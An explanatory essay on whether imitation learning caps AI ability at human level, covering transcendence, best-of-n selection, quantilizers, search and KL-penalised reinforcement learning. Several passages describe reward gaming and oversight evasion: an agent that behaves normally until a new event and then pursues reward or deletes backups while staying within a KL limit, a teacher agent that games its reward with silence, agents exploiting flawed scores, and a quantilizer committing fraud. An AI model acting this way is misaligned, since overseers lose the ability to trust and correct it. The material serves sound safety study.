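If three engineers pass 50, 60 and 90 per cent of a set of tests, a perfect copy of the group passes 67 per cent, the group's average. A developer who wants the copy to reach 90 per cent has to copy only the best engineer.

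The proof covers only single answers, and the bound can fail on a task with several steps. Suppose one chemist always gets the first step of a synthesis right and the second wrong, while another does the reverse. Neither ever completes the synthesis, but a model that imitates one of them at random at each step will complete it a quarter of the time. The bound holds only if the model takes its earlier steps into account and continues as the same chemist would.

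### Why copies often fall short

The simplest form of imitation, *behaviour cloning*, trains a model to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. A robot that grips a cup at a slight angle may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes this as a weakness of every variant of the method.

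Such errors can add up quickly. Suppose a copy makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and achieves nothing useful from its first mistake onward. On average, it loses about half a step of a 10-step task and 37 steps of a 100-step task, or about 70 times as much on a task ten times as long. If it could recover at once from each mistake, it would lose an average of only a tenth of a step on the shorter task and one step on the longer one. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

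Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that copies can do much better than this. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that the model uses one rule throughout the task, and that it is able to represent the demonstrator's rule. With a standard training objective, the copy's loss is then at most proportional to

*H* × log |Π| / *n*,

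where *H* is the number of steps, |Π| is the number of rules the model could have learned, and *n* is the number of demonstrations. The loss grows in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. If the total score at stake is fixed, however long the task, the length drops out altogether. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't widen the gap between the copy and its demonstrator.

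Human demonstrators are less consistent than the theorem requires. Foster and colleagues proved that when demonstrators act partly at random, the imitator's error sometimes unavoidably grows with the square of the task's length. The growth becomes proportional to length again under a condition roughly like being able to recover from mistakes.

Treating this shortfall as a safety margin would be unwise, because *n* is in the denominator and a developer can shrink the gap by collecting more demonstrations. A developer can also let the model act, then ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it got into. Both remedies take demonstrators' time. A company can buy thousands of hours from ordinary programmers but perhaps a few dozen from a Nobel laureate, so copies of elite people may fall further short of the originals than copies of typical workers do.

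### Always choosing the most popular answer

The proof also assumes that the model chooses each answer as often as its demonstrators did. Whoever runs the model can change this with a setting called temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Low-temperature sampling* makes the model choose its most probable outputs more often, and near zero it chooses the single most probable output almost every time.

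If chess experts chose the right move 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong moves 10 per cent of the time, a model that always played their most common choice would always be right. But if they still chose the right move 40 per cent of the time and made the same tempting mistake half the time, the model would always play that mistake.

| Temperature | Right moves if mistakes are scattered | Right moves if half of all choices are one mistake |
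|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Nobody has told the model which moves are good. The experts are also equally skilled in both columns, so an inspector can't tell from their scores alone whether the model will far exceed them or do much worse. The inspector would also need to know how often the experts make the same mistakes as each other.

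Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model trained only to imitate a set of experts outperforms the best of them. They proved that this happens at every sufficiently low sampling temperature if always choosing the model's most probable output would beat the best expert, and at none of those temperatures otherwise.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a vote. Ben, who has never played chess, faces a decent player in front of an auditorium full of weak players. The audience shouts moves, and Ben plays whichever is loudest. Each spectator sometimes blunders, but rarely when most of the others do, so Ben plays better than any of them.

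A vote can pick the right move even when every voter is usually wrong. If two experts each play the right move 40 per cent of the time, but the first otherwise makes mistake A and the second otherwise makes mistake B, then each expert's most frequent move is a mistake. Averaged over the two experts, the right move gets 40 per cent of the vote and each mistake gets 30, so the right move wins.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a low-temperature copy of a single expert outperforms that expert if the expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. For example, if a radiologist misreads one scan in twenty because she is tired or distracted, a copy of her could avoid those errors. Anyone who sets the ceiling at one person's level therefore has to say whether that means the person's average performance or their performance without slips. Some roboticists deliberately aim for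 the second. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) tries to teach a robot the action a person meant to show it, rather than the one they actually made.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on games from a database of about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The average player on the scale they used is rated around 1500.

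The models received each game as text listing the moves and the final result. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings, so they had to infer from the text where the pieces were. To rate each model, Zhang and colleagues had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which they had measured at Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

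At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a level of about 1500. That put the first model some 500 rating points above the strongest player in its training data, and by the usual rating formula a player with that lead wins about 95 per cent of the points. Neither model surpassed the players in its data at a temperature of 1, and the third model didn't at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a minority of positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder that most of them would have avoided.

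Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to too little variety in its data. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found the least variety in the set that included the strongest players. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

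That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also reached about the same rating, 1500, which may be the best a network of that size can do without being given the board position. If so, a larger model might have surpassed the third set of players too. Zhang and Malach note that an earlier chess model, Maia 1, also plays at about 1500, though it learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200.

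### Evidence outside chess

The same effect appears in a test of factual knowledge. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a network of real facts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could have been trained on them before. They created artificial experts, each of whom knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and trained the language model GPT-2 on the experts' paragraphs.

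A model trained to imitate 100 experts, who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. But the experts' errors were independent by design, which is close to the best possible case for combining their answers by vote.

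Zhang and colleagues also tested existing language models on questions about Wikipedia articles, and the models scored higher at lower temperatures. This is weaker evidence for transcendence, because the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

They caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Each good move in the chess experiment was probably one that some of the players would have found. But reliability alone can matter a great deal in long projects. If every step of an experiment must succeed, an AI that imitates a scientist but makes fewer mistakes will finish far more often than the scientist, even if it has no new ideas.

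### What happens when the demonstrators are elite

If Zhang and colleagues are right about the third chess model, imitating the best people should be safer than imitating mediocre ones, at least relative to the demonstrators' own level. Elite people probably make fewer careless mistakes, and there are fewer of them to outvote each other's errors. Many trained in the same few places, so they may also share mistakes. A model of them would have less noise to remove and might stay close to their level, though that level is much higher to begin with.

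A model that imitates experts may have more room to improve on them in research than in chess. Some of METR's machine-learning experts made no progress in a whole day, and the researchers who judged proposals for TASTE at first disagreed almost as often as they agreed. Some of that disagreement must be noise, and a model that averaged out the noise might judge proposals better than any one of the researchers.

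Shared errors are the main obstacle to surpassing the experts by imitating them. A model trained on the leading astronomers of 1500 and run at low temperature would put the earth at the centre of the universe every time. If the training data had included Copernicus, his view would have been one unusual answer among many, and low-temperature sampling would have removed it along with the careless mistakes. A low-temperature copy of an elite group could therefore be more reliable than any member and still lose the rare, correct disagreements that made some of them great. At a temperature of 1, the copy would occasionally give the Copernican answer but could not identify it as correct.

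If a regulator relies on imitation to keep an AI system at expert level, the cap is weakest for routine expert work, where people know the right answer but sometimes make mistakes. It is probably stronger for discoveries that nearly everyone misses.

### The best people in many fields at once

A model trained on specialists in many fields can have broader expertise than any of them, even if it surpasses none of them in their own speciality. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which each expert is perfect in one field and guesses at random in the others.

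Suppose ten experts each know a different field perfectly and guess at random in the other nine, on questions with five possible answers. On a law question, the lawyer is always right and each of the others is right a fifth of the time. The right answer therefore gets 28 per cent of their combined choices, and each wrong answer gets 18 per cent. A model that always gives the most common answer is right about law, and about the other nine fields for the same reason. Each expert, tested on all ten fields, scores only 28 per cent.

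Real outsiders share mistakes rather than guessing at random. Many people who have never studied physics believe that a heavy ball falls much faster than a light one, and if they answered as often as physicists did, that mistake would win the vote. Abreu and colleagues point out that such mistakes matter less when people write mostly about what they know, because physicists supply most of the text about falling objects.

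A model that imitates several experts can outperform all of them, even at a temperature of 1, if each expert writes mostly about their best subject. Suppose three experts each score 90 in their own subject and 40 in the other two, so each averages 56.7. If each writes 90 per cent of the text about their own subject and the other two write 5 per cent each, a model that copies this mix exactly would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85 in every subject. If all three wrote equal amounts about every subject, the model would average 56.7 too.

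Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts. For each question *x*, let *r* be an expert's expected score and *g* the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote. The model can outperform both Ana and Ben only if the average over all questions of

(*r*(Ana) − *r*(Ben)) × (*g*(Ana) − *g*(Ben))

is greater than zero, which means that each tends to write more on the questions where he or she is better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If Ana were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the average would be positive, but mixing in Ben's answers could only lower her score.

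Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. With enough experts, nearly all the model's answers were correct, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Its accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

An exact copy still can't do better on any one question than the best demonstrator who wrote about it, because its score on that question is a weighted average of theirs. It therefore stays within a ceiling set by the best person at each task, but almost immediately exceeds one set by any single person's ability across all tasks. A developer who hired the best person in each of a hundred fields, and asked each to write only about that field, would have nearly ideal conditions for producing a model that knows more than any human ever has.

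Training on only one person would avoid this, but one person doesn't write enough. Someone who wrote 2,000 words a day for 50 years would leave about 37 million words, while large language models learn from trillions. A developer who wants a copy of one scientist would probably have to start with a model trained on many people's writing and then train it further on hers. The result might write like her but still know law, medicine and Finnish.

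### Questions that no demonstrator could answer

A model can also exceed the per-task ceiling by combining knowledge from different experts. One expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another might know who its mayor is, but neither could name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues tested a language model with a billion parameters on questions of this kind, where the two facts needed always came from different experts.

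The model's training data included 80,000 such two-part questions in which both facts came from the same expert. The model answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, whereas a shortcut based on which names often appear together would have scored 20 per cent. Rephrasing the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. Letting it write down the intermediate step raised the score to over 60 per cent, because it could then answer each half of the question by imitating an expert who knew that half.

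So the model reached answers that none of its demonstrators could give alone, but two of them could have found any of these answers in a short conversation, so the model should be compared with a team. These were simple lookups in an artificial world, and Abreu and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the model discovered new skills. In science, connecting facts from two different fields is sometimes a discovery, and a system that did this for every pair of fields would have far more combinations to try than any two colleagues ever discuss.

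### When the demonstrator isn't human

A model trained by imitation is limited relative to whatever it imitates, which need not be a person. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They trained models to predict these estimates from the position alone. To play, a model predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without searching through continuations as Stockfish does.

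The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It reached that level by imitation alone, without any human demonstrating play of that standard to it.

In a tournament among programs, the model was rated 2299, well below the 2711 of the version of Stockfish it had learned from. At that gap, the weaker player would be expected to win less than a tenth of the points. These ratings aren't comparable with ratings earned against people. Larger models came closer to Stockfish, but none matched it. Ruoss and colleagues think a model trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the program it learns from, and they mention this as a safety advantage over methods in which a program improves by playing against itself.

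So the bound held here, but at a superhuman level. A regulator who relies on imitation has to check who or what produced the training data. A collection of mathematical proofs from late 2026 would include many by AI systems, so a model that imitated them would have some demonstrators better than any mathematician. Code that engineers wrote with an AI assistant raises the same problem, but the AI's contribution is harder to see. The safest collections date from before such tools existed, though they leave out everything people have learned since.

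### Predicting people can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that learning from human text does not limit a language model to human ability, because the model is trained to predict the next word, and predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product alone requires factoring it, which may be practically impossible.

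Ordinary writing contains milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting the text requires predicting how the experiment turned out. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model must predict one word at a time, with little computation for each. A model that predicts exactly which mistake a person will make also isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character less intelligent than herself.

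Yudkowsky's point doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, because the proof concerns what a model writes when it imitates people, while he is describing the ability it may need to do so. The scientist who wrote the results section had a laboratory and several months. A model that predicted the results correctly would do no better than the scientist did with the laboratory, but much better than the scientist could have done without it. Imitation therefore caps a system at what its demonstrators achieved with all their tools and time, though the system may reach that level without them.

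Critics accepted that nothing in training limits a model to human level, but disputed how much this reveals about real models. Brains, too, learn by predicting their next sensory input, a parallel that Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also draws. Perfect prediction would be just as impossible for a brain, and nobody infers from this that people are superhuman. A system with limited resources will use them where they help most, not to factor huge numbers. The most efficient way to predict someone's systematic mistakes may be to reason as that person does.

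One critic imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but strongly encrypted. Playing it perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. A program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing remarkable, so the difficulty of a task matters only if the system gets good enough to face it.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the common argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. The argument has lasted. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an article in the newsletter AGI Friday, restates the case against it, and its writer admits to having been confused about the argument for a long time.

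Language models have been better than people at this kind of prediction for years. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in passages from the web. People were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. A model about a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Seven people who each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses did no better than the rest.

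The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, so part of it came from the awkward way models divide up text, or from something related. Models also know more names and facts than any person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that good predictors may still be bad at planning. The small models in Shlegeris's experiment wrote much worse than people, so a superhuman score at prediction is poor evidence that a system exceeds a cap on useful work.

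Whether a cap applies depends on how a model uses its predictive ability when someone asks it for help. It may work out an answer in its own way, or it may write the steps a person would write and reach the right conclusion for the same reasons. One researcher suggested comparing the two by asking a model to forecast a news event, then asking it to predict how a thoughtful human would reason about that event, step by step. If the predicted human reasoning gives the better forecast, much of the model's usefulness comes from copying human reasoning, and its demonstrators' limits are more likely to apply. If the direct forecast is better, the model has learned something that its demonstrators didn't write down.

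The answer may vary by subject, and it can change as models grow. By 2024, a reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the question "academic", because developers no longer train models only to predict human text.

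## What selection, search and reinforcement learning add to imitation

A developer with a model that faithfully imitates one chemist can ask it for a thousand synthesis plans and keep only the best. The chemist might have written any of those plans, but the selected one is far better than her usual work. Without any retraining, selection has changed the model's reference human from the chemist on an ordinary day to the chemist at her best in a thousand attempts.

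### The best of a thousand attempts

*Best-of-n* means drawing *n* outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. The score might come from human judges, another model or a program that checks answers.

To work out how much this helps, rank everything the model could write from worst (0) to best (1). A random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The chance that all *n* outputs fall below a point *t* is *t*^*n*, so the best of them lies on average at

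*n* / (*n* + 1).

With 1,000 attempts, that is the 99.9th percentile of the chemist's own attempts.

Researchers also measure how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour. They usually use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which takes the outputs that selection picks and averages the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made them. For best-of-n it is at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

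in units called nats. For 1,000 attempts the limit is about 5.9 nats, which means that selection makes a typical chosen output up to about 370 times as likely as before (e^5.9).

| Attempts | Average percentile of the best | Standard deviations above average, on a bell curve | Largest possible divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

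Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers the developer draws. The formula is close to exact when the model almost never writes the same thing twice, as with long texts.

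### A good day and a better person

The more a person's attempts vary, the more the best of a thousand looks like the work of a better person. If someone tightens the same bolt all day, their best attempt is hardly better than their average one. A physicist's papers, however, vary enormously in how often they are cited. By Sinatra and colleagues' estimates, the best of nine papers by a median physicist would get about as many citations as a typical paper by a physicist at the 99.9th percentile of lasting ability to attract them. The best of 1,000 papers by the median physicist would get about 23 times as many citations as that physicist's typical paper. The 99.9th-percentile physicist's best paper, in a career of 28 papers, would get about 29 times as many as the median physicist's typical paper.

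That calculation assumes that someone can pick the best paper, but the citations take ten years to accumulate. A judge who has to choose today must rely on a score that matches true quality imperfectly. If the correlation between the two is ρ and both follow bell curves, selection gains only ρ times as many standard deviations as it would with a perfect score. With a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 papers would get about 2.6 times as many citations as a typical one, compared with 4.1 times for the top physicist's ordinary work.

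Selection therefore helps most where checking takes little effort. A program can test a thousand pieces of code or check a thousand formal proofs overnight. Selection adds much less to research proposals, where most models in the TASTE experiment did little better than guessing.

Selection also can't find what the person never produces. If the chemist hits on a certain route once in a thousand plans, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of finding it. If she has never learned the reaction involved and would stumble on the route once in a billion plans, a thousand attempts have about a one in a million chance, whereas a chemist who knows the reaction writes the route down every time.

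Selecting the best of many outputs helps more when the model imitates a crowd than when it imitates one person. If one demonstrator in a thousand is a genius, 1,000 outputs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that imitates her, and a good judge will pick it. The ceiling then moves from the crowd's average level towards that of its best member.

People also write drafts and throw most of them away. A fair cap would compare the system's submitted output with the engineer's submitted draft, and set how many attempts each may make and who chooses among them.

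### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way of selecting actions that limits how much harm the selection can add. Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, usually those a human might take. It ranks them by how well they serve a stated goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, the system imitates the human. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action.

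MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might crash the market if that paid well, because its goal didn't mention crashes. People rarely crash markets, so a quantilizer would rarely do so either.

The proof is short. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability that the human takes action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest until the probabilities add up to 1 again. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

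*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does. Nobody has to know or measure it, so long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the human.

A quantilizer gets the highest score possible for a system that keeps to this limit for every possible kind of harm. Such a system may not multiply any action's probability by more than 1/*q*, so it scores best by multiplying the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by exactly that much and never taking the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

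With *q* = 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1,000 times the human's. Best-of-1,000 has the same limit, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the 1,000 draws. The quantilizer does slightly better for the same risk, since a random choice from the top 0.1 per cent is on average at the 99.95th percentile.

A 1,000-fold increase in risk is tolerable only if the human is very safe to begin with. If one human action in a million is catastrophic, the quantilizer might cause a catastrophe once in a thousand actions, and a busy system takes that many in a morning. If one human action in a thousand is catastrophic, every action the quantilizer takes could be catastrophic without exceeding the limit.

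A quantilizer built on the actions of elite people has a higher ceiling for harm as well as for skill. A cashier's worst action in a million might empty a till, while a virologist's might start an epidemic.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares quantilization to picking at random from a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. The comparison works if bad options are scattered across the range of scores, but they can also be concentrated at the top. If one business decision in a thousand is fraudulent and fraud pays best, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 that ranks decisions by profit will always commit fraud.

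MIRI warns in its summary that quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions in a row. If harm comes from the combination of two choices, each made with *q* = 0.001, it can be up to a million times the human level. Pressing any one key on a keyboard is ordinary for a person, but a long enough sequence of key presses can produce a computer virus. To keep the guarantee, the system has to rank and sample whole plans, which is far harder than choosing one step at a time.

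*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) reports mixed results for quantilization in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. In all three tasks, ordinary reward-trained agents exploited the flaw and did worse than quantilizers. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the mathematical guarantee applied.

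Google DeepMind is sceptical of all these methods because it expects that making a system optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). But lower performance is part of the purpose of a capability cap.

### Choosing at every step

Selecting whole outputs works poorly on long tasks. Suppose a chess player finds a grandmaster's move half the time. The chance that he does so 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion, so a thousand games played by a copy of him would almost certainly not include one with a grandmaster's moves throughout.

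At each move, at least one of ten suggestions from the copy would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. If a perfect judge chose among them, the copy would have a 96 per cent chance of playing the whole game like a grandmaster, using only 400 suggestions. This is the simplest form of *search*, and it can raise performance far more than best-of-n applied to complete games, because it discards each mistake before the next move builds on it.

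Much of the skill now lies in the judge, which must be at least as good as the player the system is meant to match. A test of the imitating model alone would show only the skill of an ordinary club player. The whole system's ceiling depends on how good the judge is and where its judgement came from.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the best-known case. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong amateurs on about 30 million positions from their games, and the network predicted the amateur's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from wins and losses, until it beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. DeepMind used self-play games to train another network to judge who was winning.

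The finished program used the judge to search through possible continuations, with the original imitator proposing the moves to consider. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It estimated that a human would play its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, about once in 10,000 times.

The imitator thus remained part of a system that surpassed every human. It gave the winning move a low but nonzero probability, and the search selected that move. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained without human games, won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Human play had given the original program a useful starting point but did not limit how strong it became.

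### Asking for work by someone better

A user can also try to raise the ceiling by asking a model for a proof by the greatest mathematician who ever lived. Models respond to such cues. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they labelled the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report presenting a purported solution.

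Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what someone would write in a given situation. On that view, asking for better work makes the model infer a more skilled author. This is harmless as long as the most likely author is a talented person. But an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from a human champion in 1990 and from a computer in 2022.

By Bayes' rule, a request for a rare breakthrough can lead a model to imitate an AI author even if it expects most papers to be written by people. Suppose the model puts the chance that an AI wrote a given paper at 1 per cent, and that a breakthrough of the kind requested appears in one in ten million human papers and one in a thousand AI papers. Among papers with such a breakthrough, the odds are then about 100 to 1 that the author is an AI, so the model would write what it predicts an AI would write.

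This leaves the cap without a reference human. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about which AI the model would predict instead. That AI might be hostile to people, and following even a rough guess at a hostile superintelligence's advice could be dangerous. They noted that GPT-3.5 already attributed an article it had just written to "an AI writer", though its further training as an assistant may have encouraged that answer.

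To make a model less likely to predict text by an AI author, a developer could train it only on old text, filter out everything that AI wrote, or describe a world in which a disaster had destroyed the chip factories. None of these can push the probability of an AI author below the chance the model gives to a powerful AI already existing in secret and faking the evidence. Filtering also fails if it misses a few AI texts, and a hidden AI could get people to write text on its behalf.

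Their fallback is to ask for less. Careful prompts might safely draw out work better than the median human's, up to what some conceivable person or group of people could do, but hardly beyond that. They also advise making increasingly demanding requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because asking for more would add risk without benefit.

In mathematics, the safe range has probably shrunk since 2023. After the wave of AI proofs in late 2026, a model trained on recent papers could reasonably predict that the next solution to a famous open problem will come from a machine.

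### A penalty for departing from people

*Reinforcement learning* builds selection into the model itself. The model produces outputs, a scorer rewards them, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty for its divergence from the original imitator. If *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty, the best compromise gives each output a probability proportional to

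(the imitator's probability) × e^(*r*/*β*).

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the imitator is right once in a thousand times. With *β* = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000, so the model is then right 96 per cent of the time, even though the penalty is working as intended.

A theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness in the penalty. The penalty measures distance from a model of people, so a system can stay close to the model while moving far from the people. For example, an administrator might be someone who would never delete her company's backups. An imitator with limited data has too little evidence to rule deletion out, so in an unfamiliar situation it gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that deletes the backups one time in a thousand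 in that situation has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the administrator.

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. One such explanation is that the demonstrator behaves normally until some event *E*, then does whatever earns the most reward. If *E* has never happened, the data can't count against this explanation, and the imitator can mark it down only for its extra length. An agent that waits for *E* and then pursues reward therefore has a divergence of at most

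*K*(reward) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(target) + *d* bits,

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something, the target is a number that encodes how much reward the agent aims for, and *d* is a small constant. Rewards and unprecedented events can both have short descriptions, so the total can be small.

More training data hardly helps. It covers some of the simple events that had never happened before, but new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions that no dataset contains.

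They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

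Most of the trained agents' divergence from Mixtral came at the start. Once a conversation contained a few empty lines, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the silence added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats should allow only behaviour that occurs at least about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the trained agents about 85 to 89 per cent of the time.

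The trained teacher was worse than a human teacher, so the experiment is evidence about human-like conduct more than about superhuman skill. The theorem also assumes an imitator that nobody could build. But a regulator who accepted "within 10 nats of a human model" as proof of human-like behaviour would have approved the silent teacher. Its average divergence over the conversation, 0.04 nats per token, would have made it seem even closer to human.

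### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could instead ask the demonstrator when it is uncertain what they would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

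Suppose one model of a doctor predicts that she will prescribe drug X 70 per cent of the time and drug Y 30 per cent. Another predicts X 60 per cent of the time, Y 10 per cent and Z 30 per cent. The imitator uses the lower prediction for each drug, so it prescribes X 60 per cent of the time and Y 10 per cent, never prescribes Z, and asks the doctor in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. An ordinary imitator would average the two models and sometimes prescribe Z, though the doctor may never have done so.

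This cautious imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, as long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the models it treats as plausible. Actions the demonstrator would almost never take therefore stay rare. Penalizing divergence from this imitator is also at least as strict as penalizing divergence from the demonstrator, which fixes the weakness in the theorem.

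The imitator asks for help less often over time. In a simulated travel agency, it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients by imitating an employee who knew their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 requests, or 4 per cent, and no client left.

Nobody knows how to run the full method on a large language model. It also needs the demonstrator to stay available, which is harder to arrange with top experts. The method caps ability only while the system imitates. Cohen and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning with a penalty tied to the cautious imitator could still reach "decently-superhuman performance", because rewards can train the system to succeed regularly where a person succeeds only rarely.

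### What reinforcement learning adds to current models

Developers of the leading models first train them to predict a vast amount of text, then fine-tune them on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The rewards come from people's preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the long chains of reasoning in OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 to reinforcement learning.

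Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable answers teaches models anything new or only *sharpens* them, making them reliable at what they could already do occasionally. They usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the trained model solves more problems when each model gets one attempt, but the original catches up when each gets hundreds, training has probably just made the model more likely to give answers the original could already reach.

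*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning stay within the limits of what their base models can do. Several later experiments fit that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve each of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the single-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

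A plausible reason for this is that the model learns from its own successes, so a problem it never solves gives it nothing to reinforce.

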